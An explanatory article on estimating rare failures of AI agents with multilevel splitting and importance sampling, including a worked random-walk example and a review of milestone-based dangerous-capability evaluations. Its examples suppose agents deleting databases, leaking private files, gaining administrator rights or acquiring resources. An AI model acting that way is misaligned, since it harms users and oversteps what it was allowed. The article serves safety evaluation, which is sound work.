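# Branching rollouts and multilevel splitting for estimating rare failures of AI agents

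## Why rare agent failures are hard to count

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as a shell, a browser or a database. It issues a command, reads the result and continues until it finishes or gives up. In some runs it makes a serious mistake, such as deleting a table it should have kept or sending a private file to a stranger. If this happens once in ten runs, a developer can measure the rate by running the agent a few hundred times. A failure that happens once in a hundred thousand runs will probably never appear in testing, but users of a popular product may encounter it every week.

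Rare-event estimation measures how likely rare outcomes are without waiting for them to happen by chance. Engineers and physicists developed its main methods for other systems, such as repairable machinery and proteins in solution, and researchers have only recently begun to apply them to language models.

### An agent run and its failure rate

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, describe an agent run as a chain. At step k the model receives a context, C_k, which holds all earlier messages, and generates a response, G_k, which may contain reasoning, text and tool calls. The environment then returns a reply, R_k, such as the output of a shell command, which becomes part of the next step's context. The sequence C_1, G_1, R_1, G_2, R_2 and so on is the *trajectory*, the full record of one run. A *rollout* is one run of the agent from a starting state to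 the end. After the rollout a *judge*, which may be a simple program or another model, decides whether the run counts as a failure.

A failure rate also depends on the distribution the runs are drawn from. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) samples a run in two steps, first drawing a task x from the population of tasks the agent may face and then drawing a trajectory from the distribution of runs the agent produces on x. The paper works with successes, but the same construction also applies to failures. Let p(x) be the probability that a run on task x fails. The *overall failure rate* p is the average of p(x) over the task population, weighted by how often each task arrives.

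Suppose an agent never fails on 99% of its tasks and fails once in 1,000 runs on the other 1%. Its overall failure rate is 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000. The rate on a single task is a *conditional failure rate*, meaning the share of continuations from a given state, or set of states, that fail. This rate is 1 in 1,000 for the dangerous tasks and zero for the others, so no task fails at the overall rate.

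### Three sources of randomness

An agent's run depends on chance in the task it receives, the model's sampling and the environment. A language model picks each token (a word or a piece of one) at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can lead to different runs. The environment varies too. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists latency, rate limits and unstable responses as sources of variance.

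Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much an agent's results vary when the tasks stay the same. They ran three models, each inside two agent programs and at two sampling settings, ten times over the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark in which agents repair real software issues. This produced 60,000 trajectories. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical evaluations. The variation persisted at temperature 0, where the model should always choose the likeliest token, so lowering the temperature does not make an agent repeatable. They attribute the variation to the environment and to inference software (rounding, parallel processing and the batching of requests). Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. Success rates in these experiments were between roughly 16% and 64%,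 so the results concern common outcomes.

Milletarì and Kundu separate the noise between runs from the differences between tasks. If an evaluator draws M tasks at random and runs the agent N times on each, the variance of the measured rate is

τ²/M + E[p(x)(1 − p(x))]/(MN)

where τ² is the variance of p(x) across tasks and E is the average over tasks. Repeating runs on the same tasks shrinks only the run-noise term, the one divided by MN. For a fixed total number of runs, the variance is therefore smallest when every run gets a fresh task. This matters a good deal for rare failures. In the example above, a benchmark of 50 randomly chosen tasks has a 60% chance of containing no dangerous task at all, and then a million repeats would not produce one failure. The formula assumes that the tasks are independent draws from the population. Benchmark authors often choose tasks deliberately, and Milletarì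 and Kundu warn that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix.

### Studies that estimate different probabilities

Published studies differ in which of these sources they hold fixed, so they estimate different probabilities. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026), *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) and *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) each fix one prompt and estimate how often the model's random sampling leads to the failure. The result is a failure rate conditional on that prompt. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) varies the prompts, and the model may respond to each one deterministically, in which case all the randomness comes from the prompt. Neither kind of estimate is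 an overall failure rate for an agent in use, which depends on variation in tasks, sampling and environment together.

There are several ways to summarise the risk for the same model and prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines three measures over a set of n queries. All three are based on each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a sampled response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The table below applies these measures to two invented sets of 100,000 queries with the same average failure rate.

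| Quantity | One query always fails, the rest never do | Every query fails once in 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Worst-query risk (highest elicitation probability in the set) | 1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Behaviour frequency (share of queries above a threshold, here 0.5) | 1 in 100,000 | 0 |
| Aggregate risk (chance of at least one failure if each query runs once) | 1 | 0.63 |

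In the left-hand column, the developer has one prompt to find and repair. In the right-hand column there is no such prompt, and the developer would find the problem only by sampling very many responses. Before comparing "one in 100,000" from two papers, a reader should check which row each figure belongs to.

### The cost of naive Monte Carlo

The obvious way to estimate the failure probability p is *naive Monte Carlo*, which runs the agent n times independently from the start and divides the number of failures by n. This estimate is *unbiased*, meaning correct on average over many repetitions, but any single estimate can be far off. If an agent fails on average once in 100,000 runs, a test of 10,000 runs will show no failures about nine times in ten, giving an estimate of zero. Otherwise the estimate will be at least 1 in 10,000, which is ten times the true rate.

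The usual measure of precision is the *relative error*, the standard deviation of the estimate divided by the true value. A single run has relative error √((1 − p)/p), a formula that appears in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (2020). Averaging n independent runs divides it by √n, so for small p

relative error ≈ 1/√(np).

The expected number of failures in n runs with failure probability p is np, and precision depends only on this number. A relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures, or 10 million runs at a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. Liu and colleagues give a million runs as the order of sample size needed for an event about this rare; that many runs would yield about ten failures and a relative error of 32%. Each tenfold drop in the failure rate requires ten times as many runs for the same relative error. Yang and colleagues estimate that a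 10% error at a probability of one in a billion takes about 10^11 runs.

For short pieces of text from a small model, 10 million samples may be affordable. Agent runs are much longer. The 60,000 trajectories of Bjarnason and colleagues used 25.58 billion tokens and 1.88 million tool calls, or about 426,000 tokens and 31 tool calls per run. At that rate, 10 million runs would take more than 4 trillion tokens and some 300 million tool calls. They would estimate the failure rate of only one version of one agent, and changing the model or system prompt would require another 10 million runs. Coding agents may use unusually many tokens, but even a tenth of that total would be more than most developers could justify.

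### What zero failures tell a tester

In practice a developer will stop at a few thousand runs, and for a rare failure the count will usually be zero. A count of zero still puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 10,000 runs without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If the rate were higher, at least 95% of such tests would show a failure.

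The bound is thirty times the example's rate of 1 in 100,000. Lowering it to that rate would take about 300,000 runs without a failure, and an agent whose true rate was 1 in 100,000 would pass such a test only one time in twenty.

Agents run far more often in deployment than in testing. Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, had more than 5 million weekly active users in June 2026, according to the company's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). If each user started just one run a week, a failure at the 3-in-10,000 bound would occur 1,500 times a week, and a failure at 1 in 100,000 would occur 50 times. One run a week is surely too low, since Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. The calculation also assumes that users' tasks resemble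 the test tasks. Jones and colleagues treat a mismatch between the two as a separate reason evaluations miss failures, and one that can remain however many runs the tester adds.

### Two ways to see more failures

Precision depends on the number of failures observed, so the solution is to observe more failures per run while still accounting for how rare they are. *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (2007) presents splitting and importance sampling as the established alternatives to naive Monte Carlo, and most work on rare failures of language models builds on one or the other.

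Splitting repeatedly continues runs that come close to failure. Suppose that an agent destroys data only after gaining administrator rights, that it gains them in 1 run out of 100, and that 1 in 1,000 of the runs with those rights ends in destruction. The overall failure rate is again 1 in 100,000. A tester starts 10,000 runs, and about 100 of them reach administrator rights, a *near-miss state* from which failure is much more likely than from the start. The tester saves a *snapshot* of each of these runs, a copy of the agent's context and its environment, and starts 100 *forks* from it, which are continuations with fresh randomness. About ten of these 10,000 forks fail. To estimate the overall failure rate, the tester multiplies the share of runs that reached the state by the share of forks that failed. On average, 20,000 ordinary runs would have produced only 0.2 failures. Ten failures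 among forks give a less precise estimate than ten independent failures, because forks of one snapshot share a history.

The procedure becomes *multilevel splitting* when it has several intermediate stages. It needs a *progress score*, a number for how close an unfinished run is to failure, and *levels*, the thresholds on that score at which runs fork. *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* (2019) gives a coin-tossing example in which the rare event is three heads and the score is the number of heads so far. Few agent failures can be tracked with such a simple count. The ideal score would be the *value function*, the true probability that a run in a given state will end in failure, but knowing that function would mean already knowing p, which is its value at the start.

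*Importance sampling* makes failures more common and then corrects the estimate. The tester draws runs from a *proposal*, an altered model or distribution in which the failure happens often, and gives each run a *weight* equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal. Suppose the original agent issues a destructive command with probability 1 in 100,000, the proposal does so with probability 1 in 10, and every route to failure becomes more likely by the same factor. Each failure then has a weight of 1/10,000, and a thousand runs give about 100 failures and an estimate near the true rate. But an agent can usually reach the same failure by many routes, and Yang and colleagues explain that a proposal that favours some of them leaves others with too little probability. Runs along the neglected routes are then rare but have very large weights, and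 the estimate tends to be too low until one appears. Badly designed importance sampling can do much worse than naive Monte Carlo.

Most published evidence for both techniques comes from single text outputs rather than agent runs. Yang and colleagues open with agents that delete production databases, but their main experiments estimate how often a chosen token appears in at most 50 tokens of text from GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. Dorman and colleagues studied a model of children's stories with 8 million parameters. Liu and colleagues studied stories and single replies to harmful requests, from models of up to 8 billion parameters. In all three studies the model wrote its text without interacting with an environment, so there was no database to copy and restore, and no randomness from outside the model. An agent run in the Bjarnason experiments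 was more than 8,000 times longer than a 50-token output. Efficiency gains on such short texts are a reason to try the methods on agents, but only tests on agents can show how large the gains are there.

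## Multilevel splitting on a problem with a known answer

Multilevel splitting began in nuclear physics. John von Neumann had the idea during the Manhattan Project but did not publish it, according to *Multistability and rare spontaneous transitions in barotropic β-plane turbulence* (2020), which applies a modern version to turbulent flows. Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris described the method in print in 1951, as a way to estimate how many particles get through a shield that absorbs nearly all of them. *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities* (1999) quotes their recipe, in which a particle that enters a more important region becomes two, each with half the original weight, and the simulation follows them independently.

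Telecommunications engineers adopted the method forty years later. A network switch loses data when its buffer overflows, and design standards required overflows to be so rare that ordinary simulation almost never produced one. In 1991 Manuel and José Villén-Altamirano published RESTART, a version of splitting for such problems. Glasserman and colleagues then worked out how many copies to make at each stage and proved that the method is close to the best possible under certain conditions. Other researchers have used splitting to estimate how often aircraft come too close to each other in a model of air traffic. In the 2000s Frédéric Cérou, Arnaud Guyader and others developed adaptive versions, which choose the levels during the simulation.

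### A walk with an exact answer

A walker starts at position 1 on a line numbered from 0 to 20. At each step it moves up one position with probability 1/3 and down one with probability 2/3. It stops at 0 or 20, and reaching 20 is the rare event. The walker's position is the progress score, and every position from 2 to 20 is a level.

The exact answer comes from the value function. Let h(k) be the probability that a walker at position k reaches 20 before 0. The walker's next position is either k + 1 or k − 1, so

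h(k) = (1/3) h(k+1) + (2/3) h(k−1),

with h(0) = 0 and h(20) = 1. Blanchet, Leder and Shi (2011), in *Analysis of a Splitting Estimator for Rare Event Probabilities in Jackson Networks*, set up the same kind of equation for networks of queues. Multiplying by 3 and rearranging gives

h(k+1) − h(k) = 2 [h(k) − h(k−1)].

Each gap is twice the gap below it. The first gap is h(1), so h(k) is h(1) multiplied by 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 2^(k−1), which equals 2^k − 1. Since h(20) = 1,

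h(1) = 1/(2^20 − 1) = 1/1,048,575,

or about 9.5 in ten million.

The same reasoning gives the conditional rate at each level. Let p_k be the probability that a walker at k reaches k + 1 before 0. Putting the upper end of the line at k + 1 instead of 20 gives

p_k = (2^k − 1)/(2^(k+1) − 1).

The first few values of p_k are 1/3, 3/7, 7/15 and 15/31, and later ones are very close to 1/2. To reach 20 the walker must reach 2, then 3, and so on, so the probability of reaching 20 is the product p_1 × p_2 × ... × p_19. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, which leaves 1/(2^20 − 1) again. Splitting estimates the nineteen factors and multiplies them. Each factor is at least 1/3, so none of the steps is a rare event.

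We can solve this walk exactly without simulation. An analyst can also solve the equations for a queueing network, although Blanchet and colleagues show that splitting takes fewer operations when the network is large. Nobody can write down such equations for an AI agent, so running the agent is the only way to learn the rates.

### The algorithm

The *fixed-effort* form uses the same number of runs, n, at every stage.

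1. Start n independent runs at position 1. Continue each one until it reaches 2 or falls to 0.
2. Count the runs that reached 2 and save a snapshot of each at the moment it arrived. The share that arrived is the estimate of p_1.
3. Start n forks from these snapshots, using each snapshot about equally often and giving every fork fresh random numbers. Continue each fork until it reaches 3 or falls to 0. The share that reaches 3 is the estimate of p_2.
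4. Repeat for each level up to 20. If no fork reaches the next level, stop and report zero.
5. Multiply the nineteen shares.

Each run within a stage is a *stage run*. A stage run that starts at 15 and falls to 9 has not failed yet, because it may still reach 16. So the tester has to continue it until it reaches 16 or 0.

The *fixed-splitting* form instead sets the number of forks per arrival. Two is a natural choice here because about half of all stage runs succeed.

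1. Start N independent runs at position 1.
2. Whenever a run reaches a new level below 20, replace it with two forks from that point, each with fresh random numbers.
3. Continue every fork until it reaches the next level or falls to 0.
4. Count the arrivals at 20 and divide by N × 2^18, because the walker passes eighteen levels at which it can fork.

Fixed splitting can use less storage than fixed effort. With fixed effort, the tester doesn't know how many forks each snapshot should have until the whole stage is finished, and must keep every snapshot until then. With fixed splitting, the tester can follow one fork to its end before returning to the next, which takes at most one saved state per level, according to *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation*. A walker's state is a single number, so storage is negligible here, but it would matter more if each snapshot held a copy of a database.

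### Why the estimate is unbiased

The argument is easiest for fixed splitting. We can treat every run that falls to 0 as if it also forked at the levels it never reached, producing copies that have already failed. Each start then leads to exactly 2^18 endings, one for every sequence of choices between the first and second fork. The path along any one sequence, such as always taking the first fork, is an ordinary run of the walker, since each fork resumes from the exact position reached and draws new steps with the usual probabilities. It therefore ends at 20 with probability h(1).

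This holds for each of the N × 2^18 sequences. Many of them share most of their history, so their outcomes are not independent, but their expected values still add. The expected number of arrivals at 20 is therefore N × 2^18 × h(1), and dividing the observed number by N × 2^18 gives an estimate of h(1) that is correct on average.

For fixed effort, the proof is by induction on the stages. Suppose the product of the first k − 1 shares is correct on average. Whatever happened in those stages, the next n forks start at position k and each succeeds with probability p_k, so the next share has expected value p_k, and multiplying by it keeps the product correct on average. If an earlier stage produced no arrivals, the product is already zero and the later shares do not matter. *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* gives this induction for levels that contain many different states, where the proof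 requires each stage to start from states distributed as the process itself reaches them.

### Variance and cost

Within one stage the estimate is a naive Monte Carlo estimate of p_k. Its relative variance, the square of its relative error, is (1 − p_k)/(n p_k). In this walk the nineteen shares are independent under fixed effort, because every stage starts from the same position whatever happened before. The relative variance of their product is therefore

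(1 + (1 − p_1)/(n p_1)) × ... × (1 + (1 − p_19)/(n p_19)) − 1,

and when n is large this is very nearly the sum of the separate terms:

relative variance ≈ Σ (1 − p_k)/(n p_k).

For the walk, (1 − p_k)/p_k equals 1 + 1/(2^k − 1), which is 2 at the first stage, 4/3 at the second and close to 1 from then on. The sum over nineteen stages is about 20.6, so the relative variance is 20.6/n. Reaching a relative error of 10% requires a relative variance of 0.01, which takes about 2,060 runs of each stage, or about 39,000 stage runs in total. Naive Monte Carlo would need about 105 million full runs.

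Splitting needs about 2,700 times fewer runs, but its runs are longer, so it needs only about 590 times fewer steps (about 534,000 against 315 million). An ordinary run lasts three steps on average, because most walkers fall from 1 to 0 almost at once. Stage runs average 13.6 steps over all stages, and those that start at 19 average about 27, since about half of them fall all the way back to 0. With AI agents, splitting likewise reduces the number of runs more than the total work whenever a run that has come close to failure takes a long time to finish safely.

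Stopping stage runs that have fallen far behind cuts this work. Glasserman and colleagues discarded any run whose queue had become ten customers shorter than at its start. This biases the estimate, because some of those runs would have recovered. For the walk, a cutoff of ten positions saves about a quarter of the steps and makes the estimate 0.4% too low on average. A cutoff of five saves more than half the steps but makes the estimate 19% too low. RESTART reduces the work without bias. When a run splits, one copy counts as the original, and any other copy stops as soon as it falls below the level where it was created. The original continues and can split again if it climbs back. The surviving runs share more history, which raises the variance, and *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* reports that RESTART is better than ordinary splitting on some problems and worse on others.

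The number of levels makes less difference. The same paper shows that, in a simplified case where every stage run takes the same amount of computation, the best spacing gives each stage a conditional rate of e^(−2), or about 0.135. That means about seven stages for a probability of one in a million. In the walk, seven stages with levels at 2, 5, 8, 11, 14, 17 and 20 need about 32,600 stage runs for a 10% error, a sixth fewer than nineteen stages need. But the stage runs are longer, and the total number of steps rises to about 673,000. Efficiency changes fairly little near the optimum, and the better spacing depends on whether the tester wants to minimize runs or steps.

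### Too many or too few forks

Fixed splitting is much more sensitive to its settings. Lagnoux and Lezaud (2016), in *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities*, give a formula for its variance. With N starts and R forks per arrival, the relative variance for this walk is

(1/N) Σ 2^k / R^(k−1), summed over k from 1 to 19.

With two forks every term equals 2, and the relative variance is 38/N. The table shows what other choices cost.

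| Forks per arrival | Starts needed for 10% error | Total stage runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (naive Monte Carlo) | 105 million | 168 million |
| 1.5 on average (one or two at random) | 165,000 | 440,000 |
| 2 | 3,800 | 39,000 |
| 3 | 600 | 1.3 million |

With 1.5 forks per arrival, fewer than 3 starts in 1,000 produce a fork at position 19 on average, so the tester is again waiting for rare successes. With three forks per arrival, each start leads to about 740 forks at position 19. The tester has to run all of them, but their outcomes add little information because they descend from a few ancestors. Two forks per arrival take as much computation as fixed effort because the rates are close to 1/2.

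Glasserman and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulations of a queue whose server is sometimes unavailable. They estimated the probability that the queue grows to 40 customers before emptying, which is about 2 in 10^15, and ran each setting for about 500 seconds. Five forks per arrival, close to the ideal of 5.4, gave an estimate within 2% of the true value, with an error margin of 6%. With three forks, the estimate was less than half the true value and the margin was 182%. With eight, the simulation completed only 1,150 starts, compared with 490,000 with five.

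In fixed splitting, the rule is to make about 1/p forks when a fraction p of them will reach the next level, so that on average one fork per arrival gets through. When 1/p is not a whole number, rounding it can cause a large error over many levels. In one case the ideal was 2.33 forks per arrival, and with two forks the expected number of runs reaching the last level was only about 0.001 per start. Choosing randomly between two and three forks, with an average of 2.33, solved the problem. Because p is unknown in practice, the tester needs a pilot run to estimate it. Fixed effort avoids this difficulty, since the number of runs cannot explode or drift slowly to zero, and *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* recommends it as the more robust choice. However, its stages depend on shared snapshots, so the tester has to repeat the whole procedure several times to measure its error, whereas in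 fixed splitting each of the N starts already gives an independent estimate.

### Choosing the levels during the run

Both forms assume that the tester knows where to put the levels. In the walk, every position can serve as a level. With an unfamiliar progress score, the tester may place levels so far apart that no run succeeds at some stage, or so close together that they waste runs on stages that almost always succeed. Adaptive splitting uses the runs to place the levels. Bréhier, Goudenège and Tudela (2015), in *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting*, study a version that works as follows.

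1. Run n copies of the process to the end and record the highest score that each one reached.
2. Find the k runs with the lowest highest scores. The best score among these k becomes the next level.
3. Replace each of the k runs with a new one drawn from the runs that exceed this level. In a simulation that can fork, this means copying a surviving run up to the moment it first passed the level and continuing with fresh randomness.
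4. Multiply the running estimate by 1 − k/n, the share of runs that survived.
5. Repeat until the new level is at or beyond the target, then multiply by the share of runs that reached the target.

The survival rate at each level is fixed in advance, and the number of rounds needed to reach the target is random. Bréhier and colleagues prove that, for a large number of runs n, the relative variance approaches −ln(p)/n for any k. For a probability of one in 1,048,575, this is 13.9/n. Nineteen fixed levels in the walk gave 20.6/n, so very closely spaced levels give a more precise estimate with the same number of runs.

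Choosing levels adaptively can bias the estimate, because the same runs determine both where a level lies and how many runs appear to pass it. An early adaptive method by Cérou and Guyader was biased, although its estimates converged to the truth as the number of runs grew. The version above is unbiased for any n and k in an idealised setting, where each replacement is an independent draw from the runs above the level and no two runs can have the same score.

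The walk does not meet the condition about equal scores, because its positions are whole numbers and at most levels about half of the runs tie for the lowest score. If the tester removes the tied runs one at a time and multiplies by 1 − 1/n each time, the factor after n/2 removals is about 0.61 instead of 0.5. This error compounds over nineteen levels, and with many runs the final estimate is nearly 60 times too high. The tester can correct this by removing all tied runs together and multiplying by the share that remains. The procedure is then the same as fixed effort with a level at every position, so adaptation gains nothing. Scores used for language models may also be coarse, such as a count of completed steps or a grade from 1 to 10, and the same error could easily go unnoticed there because there would be no exact answer to check against.

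*Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (2015) gives a general framework in which adaptive splitting remains unbiased. Cérou and Guyader (2014), in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, analyse a related method that sets each level so that a chosen share of the samples, typically three quarters, lies beyond it. They show that with many samples it is as precise as splitting with optimally placed fixed levels. Their version moves the samples by small random changes, as subset simulation does. Their result concerns large samples, so it does not rule out bias in a small test. To avoid possible bias, a tester can use a pilot run to place the levels and then estimate the rates with entirely new runs. The levels are fixed before the new runs begin, so the ordinary proof of unbiasedness applies.

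### What the method requires

The proofs depend on three conditions that are trivial to meet for a walker on a line.

A snapshot must contain everything that affects the future. The walker's position is enough here because its next step depends on nothing else. If the walker were more likely to go up after an upward step, the snapshot would also need to record the last step. Every walker arriving at a new level has just stepped up, and forks restored from the position alone would lose that information. They would climb less often than the original runs, and the estimate would be too low however many forks the tester made.

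Every fork must also draw its own random numbers. If all n forks in a stage replayed the same random sequence, they would all succeed or all fail. The product of the nineteen shares would then be 1 with probability h(1) and 0 otherwise, the same as running the walker once. The estimate would still be unbiased, but the 39,000 stage runs would give no more information than that single run.

Each stage must start from states the process itself produces, in the proportions in which it reaches them. Suppose that 90% of the runs reaching a level arrive in state A, from which 0.1% of continuations fail, and 10% arrive in state B, from which 10% fail. The conditional failure rate at this level is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 1.09%. A tester who forked one example of each state equally would get about 5%, nearly five times the true rate. Writing near-miss states by hand has the same problem unless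 the tester knows how often each one arises.

### Why this example is easy

The walker moves one position at a time, so it always enters level 12 at position 12. All snapshots at a given level are therefore identical, and saving one works as well as saving a thousand. By contrast, in the example with states A and B, if a tester saved five snapshots, all five would be in state A 59% of the time. Forks from those five would then give a rate of about 0.1%, ten times too low, no matter how many the tester ran.

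Lagnoux and Lezaud's formula has a separate term for this effect, which depends on how much the probability of eventual failure varies among the states at a level. The term is zero when those probabilities are all equal. For states A and B, it leaves a relative variance of about 7.4 divided by the number of runs that arrived, even with unlimited forks. Reducing the error from this level alone to 10% therefore takes about 740 independent arrivals.

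Position is also a perfect progress score for the walk, because the value function h(k) rises with every step up. Glasserman and colleagues tested a case in which the obvious score is incomplete. Customers pass through two queues in a row, and the rare event is that the second queue grows to 100 before the system empties. They set the levels by the length of the second queue. When the second server was the bottleneck, splitting estimated the probability as 9.7 × 10^−31, against a true value of 1.05 × 10^−30. When the first server was the bottleneck, the estimate was 7.9 × 10^−32, with an error margin of 188%, which is 40 times too low against a true value of 3.2 × 10^−30. They explain that when the first server is the bottleneck, the overflow usually happens after a long first queue builds up and then drains into the second. Splitting on the second queue alone mostly forked runs whose first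 queue was nearly empty, and those seldom went on to overflow.

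## Estimating an agent's success from human-defined milestones

AI agents have no built-in scale like the walker's position, which gave the tester a level at every step, so the first evaluators to use staged estimates on them wrote the stages by hand. The earliest clear example is *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), by Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They wanted to know how likely an agent was to complete hard, dangerous tasks, such as acquiring resources for itself, that it would nearly always fail. The rare event here is a success, but the estimator is the same as for a rare failure.

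The team first ran the whole task several times. If no run succeeded, they split the task into milestones. When the agent could not pass a milestone, a human expert helped it, and the team discounted the result to account for the help. As a last resort, they calculated the probability the model assigned to a human-written solution.

### The milestone method

A milestone is a subtask that marks partial progress. The method assumes that an agent can solve the task only by passing every milestone in a fixed order, so that for n milestones

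P(success) = P(M_1) × P(M_2 | M_1) × ... × P(M_n | M_(n−1)).

To estimate each factor, the evaluator starts the agent as if it had already passed the earlier milestones and counts how often it passes the next one. Phuong and colleagues prepared these starting states from a "golden" solution, a correct series of steps written by a person, and ran the agent ten times at each milestone. They assumed beforehand that every pass rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely, updated on the results, and reported an upper limit that the product of the pass rates would stay below with 97.5% probability.

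In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026), the task "Implement paper" had four milestones. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Google's models at the time, each failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. The paper puts the upper limit on the chance of success below 1 in 2,700. By the same calculation, forty failed runs of the whole task would have given a limit of only about 1 in 12. The much lower limit depends on the assumption that the agent must pass four separate stages and seldom passes any one of them.

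When the assumption holds, the method gains precision in the same way as splitting. If a task has two stages of equal length and the agent passes each one 5% of the time, 100 runs of each stage take about as much computation as 100 full runs but give an estimate with about 9.6 times less variance.

### Expert best-of-N and the golden solution

In the expert best-of-N method, the evaluator samples N actions at each step and sorts them by the probability the model gave them. A human expert reads down the list and picks the first action that seems likely to make progress, and the agent continues from there.

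If the expert picks the action in position i, the method charges log2(i(i + 1)) bits of help, which is the same as multiplying the estimate by 1/(i(i + 1)). The discount is 1/2 for the first action on the list, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. Over k steps, with i_j the position chosen at step j,

P(success) ≈ 1/(i_1(i_1 + 1)) × ... × 1/(i_k(i_k + 1)).

If the expert picks the first, first, second, first and third actions in a five-step run, the estimate is 1 in 576.

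The golden-solution method samples nothing. The evaluator feeds the human solution to the model piece by piece and records the probability the model gives to each token of the solution's actions, including any written reasoning. Tool outputs are part of the context, but the evaluator does not score them. With a_1 to a_m as the action tokens,

P(success) ≈ P(a_1 | context) × P(a_2 | context, a_1) × ... × P(a_m | everything before it).

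This is the probability of one solution, so it is at best a lower bound on the success rate. A solution of 200 action tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of less than one in a billion, even if the agent can solve the task with thousands of other wordings. A lower bound does little to help an evaluator rule out a dangerous capability.

### An independent check on ten tasks

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested the first two methods, but not the golden-solution method, on tasks that agents solve often enough for direct measurement. The ten tasks had two to eight milestones each and involved terminal commands, Python code, logic and arithmetic. They chose tasks in which each step needs the result of the one before, which should favour the milestone method. GPT-4o did six of the tasks and GPT-3.5-turbo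 did four, so the results are for models that are now old.

The team ran each task 100 times from start to finish, with a limit of 30 messages, and ran each milestone 100 times. For expert best-of-N, they ran each task three times and sampled 16 actions at each step. They graded the full runs in two ways. Under ordered grading, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the right value for every milestone, in order, and the right final answer. Under outcome grading, only the final answer counted.

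| Task | Model | Milestones | Measured, ordered grading | Milestone estimate (upper limit) | Measured, outcome grading | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a script twice | GPT-3.5 | 2 | 1% | 0.1% (0.3%) | 3% | 0.8% |
| Debug a program | GPT-3.5 | 2 | 30% | 36.4% (45.2%) | 40% | 5.0% |
| Marathon pace to the Moon | GPT-3.5 | 2 | 20% | 17.6% (23.2%) | 25% | 0.0% |
| Collatz sequence | GPT-4o | 3 | 72% | 66.6% (75.3%) | 76% | 13.8% |
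| Secret Santa puzzle | GPT-4o | 3 | 38% | 31.7% (39.8%) | 48% | 1.7% |
| Scavenger hunt in folders | GPT-4o | 5 | 46% | 39.2% (47.7%) | 79% | 0.4% |
| Food sales | GPT-4o | 2 | 73% | 76.9% (84.4%) | 95% | 5.5% |
| Fibonacci calculation | GPT-4o | 3 | 27% | 24.8% (32.8%) | 29% | 1.7% |
| Freon volume | GPT-4o | 2 | 58% | 55.6% (64.9%) | 91% | 0.2% |
| Repeated doubling | GPT-3.5 | 8 | 96% | 95.2% (96.6%) | 96% | 0.4% |

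The milestone method did well under ordered grading. Its estimates average 44.4%, compared with a measured 46.1%, and the measured rate falls outside the method's interval only for the script task. That miss is weak evidence against the method, because the measured 1% is a single success in 100 runs. If the true rate were 0.3%, the interval's upper limit, 100 runs would still include at least one success about a quarter of the time.

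Under outcome grading, the measured average rises to 58.2%. The milestone estimate is too low on all ten tasks, and on seven of them the measured rate is above the upper limit. On two of the seven, the marathon and Collatz tasks, the measured rate exceeds the limit by less than two percentage points, which is within the sampling error of 100 runs. The gaps on the scavenger hunt (79% against 39.2%), the freon task and the food sales task are far too large to be explained by sampling error.

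Expert best-of-N underestimated the agent's success rate on every task under either grading, usually by a factor of ten or more. On the doubling task, which GPT-3.5 almost always solved, it estimated a success rate of 0.4%.

Only one of the ten tasks had a success rate below 20%, so the check provides little evidence about how the methods behave at success rates around one in 10,000, the range Phuong and colleagues designed them for.

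### Solutions that skip a milestone

The milestone method underestimates success mostly because it defines success more narrowly. Its estimates average 13.8 points below the outcome-graded rates, and 12.1 of those points come from grading the same full runs by milestones instead of by outcome. In the scavenger hunt, a third of all runs reached the right final answer without submitting every intermediate value correctly in order. The milestone product excludes these runs because it estimates the probability of solving the task by the prescribed route. More trials would make the estimate more precise but would not correct for the excluded runs.

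Some tasks have only one sensible route, such as Phuong and colleagues' Bitcoin wallet task, for which it is hard to think of another order of steps. They found it hard to define any milestones for a task in which the agent builds a computer worm, because the steps depend on how the language model that the worm queries behaves. Højmark and colleagues point out that an agent debugging a large codebase could reasonably start with any of several bugs. They expect the problem of multiple reasonable routes to grow as tasks become more complex.

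With rare failures, the same mistake makes an agent look safer than it is. Suppose a tester assumes that an agent must gain administrator rights before it can delete a database, and makes gaining them a milestone. If the agent sometimes deletes the database through a maintenance script that already has those rights, the product of the milestone probabilities excludes those failures. The tester needs stages that every route to failure passes through, or a separate estimate for each route.

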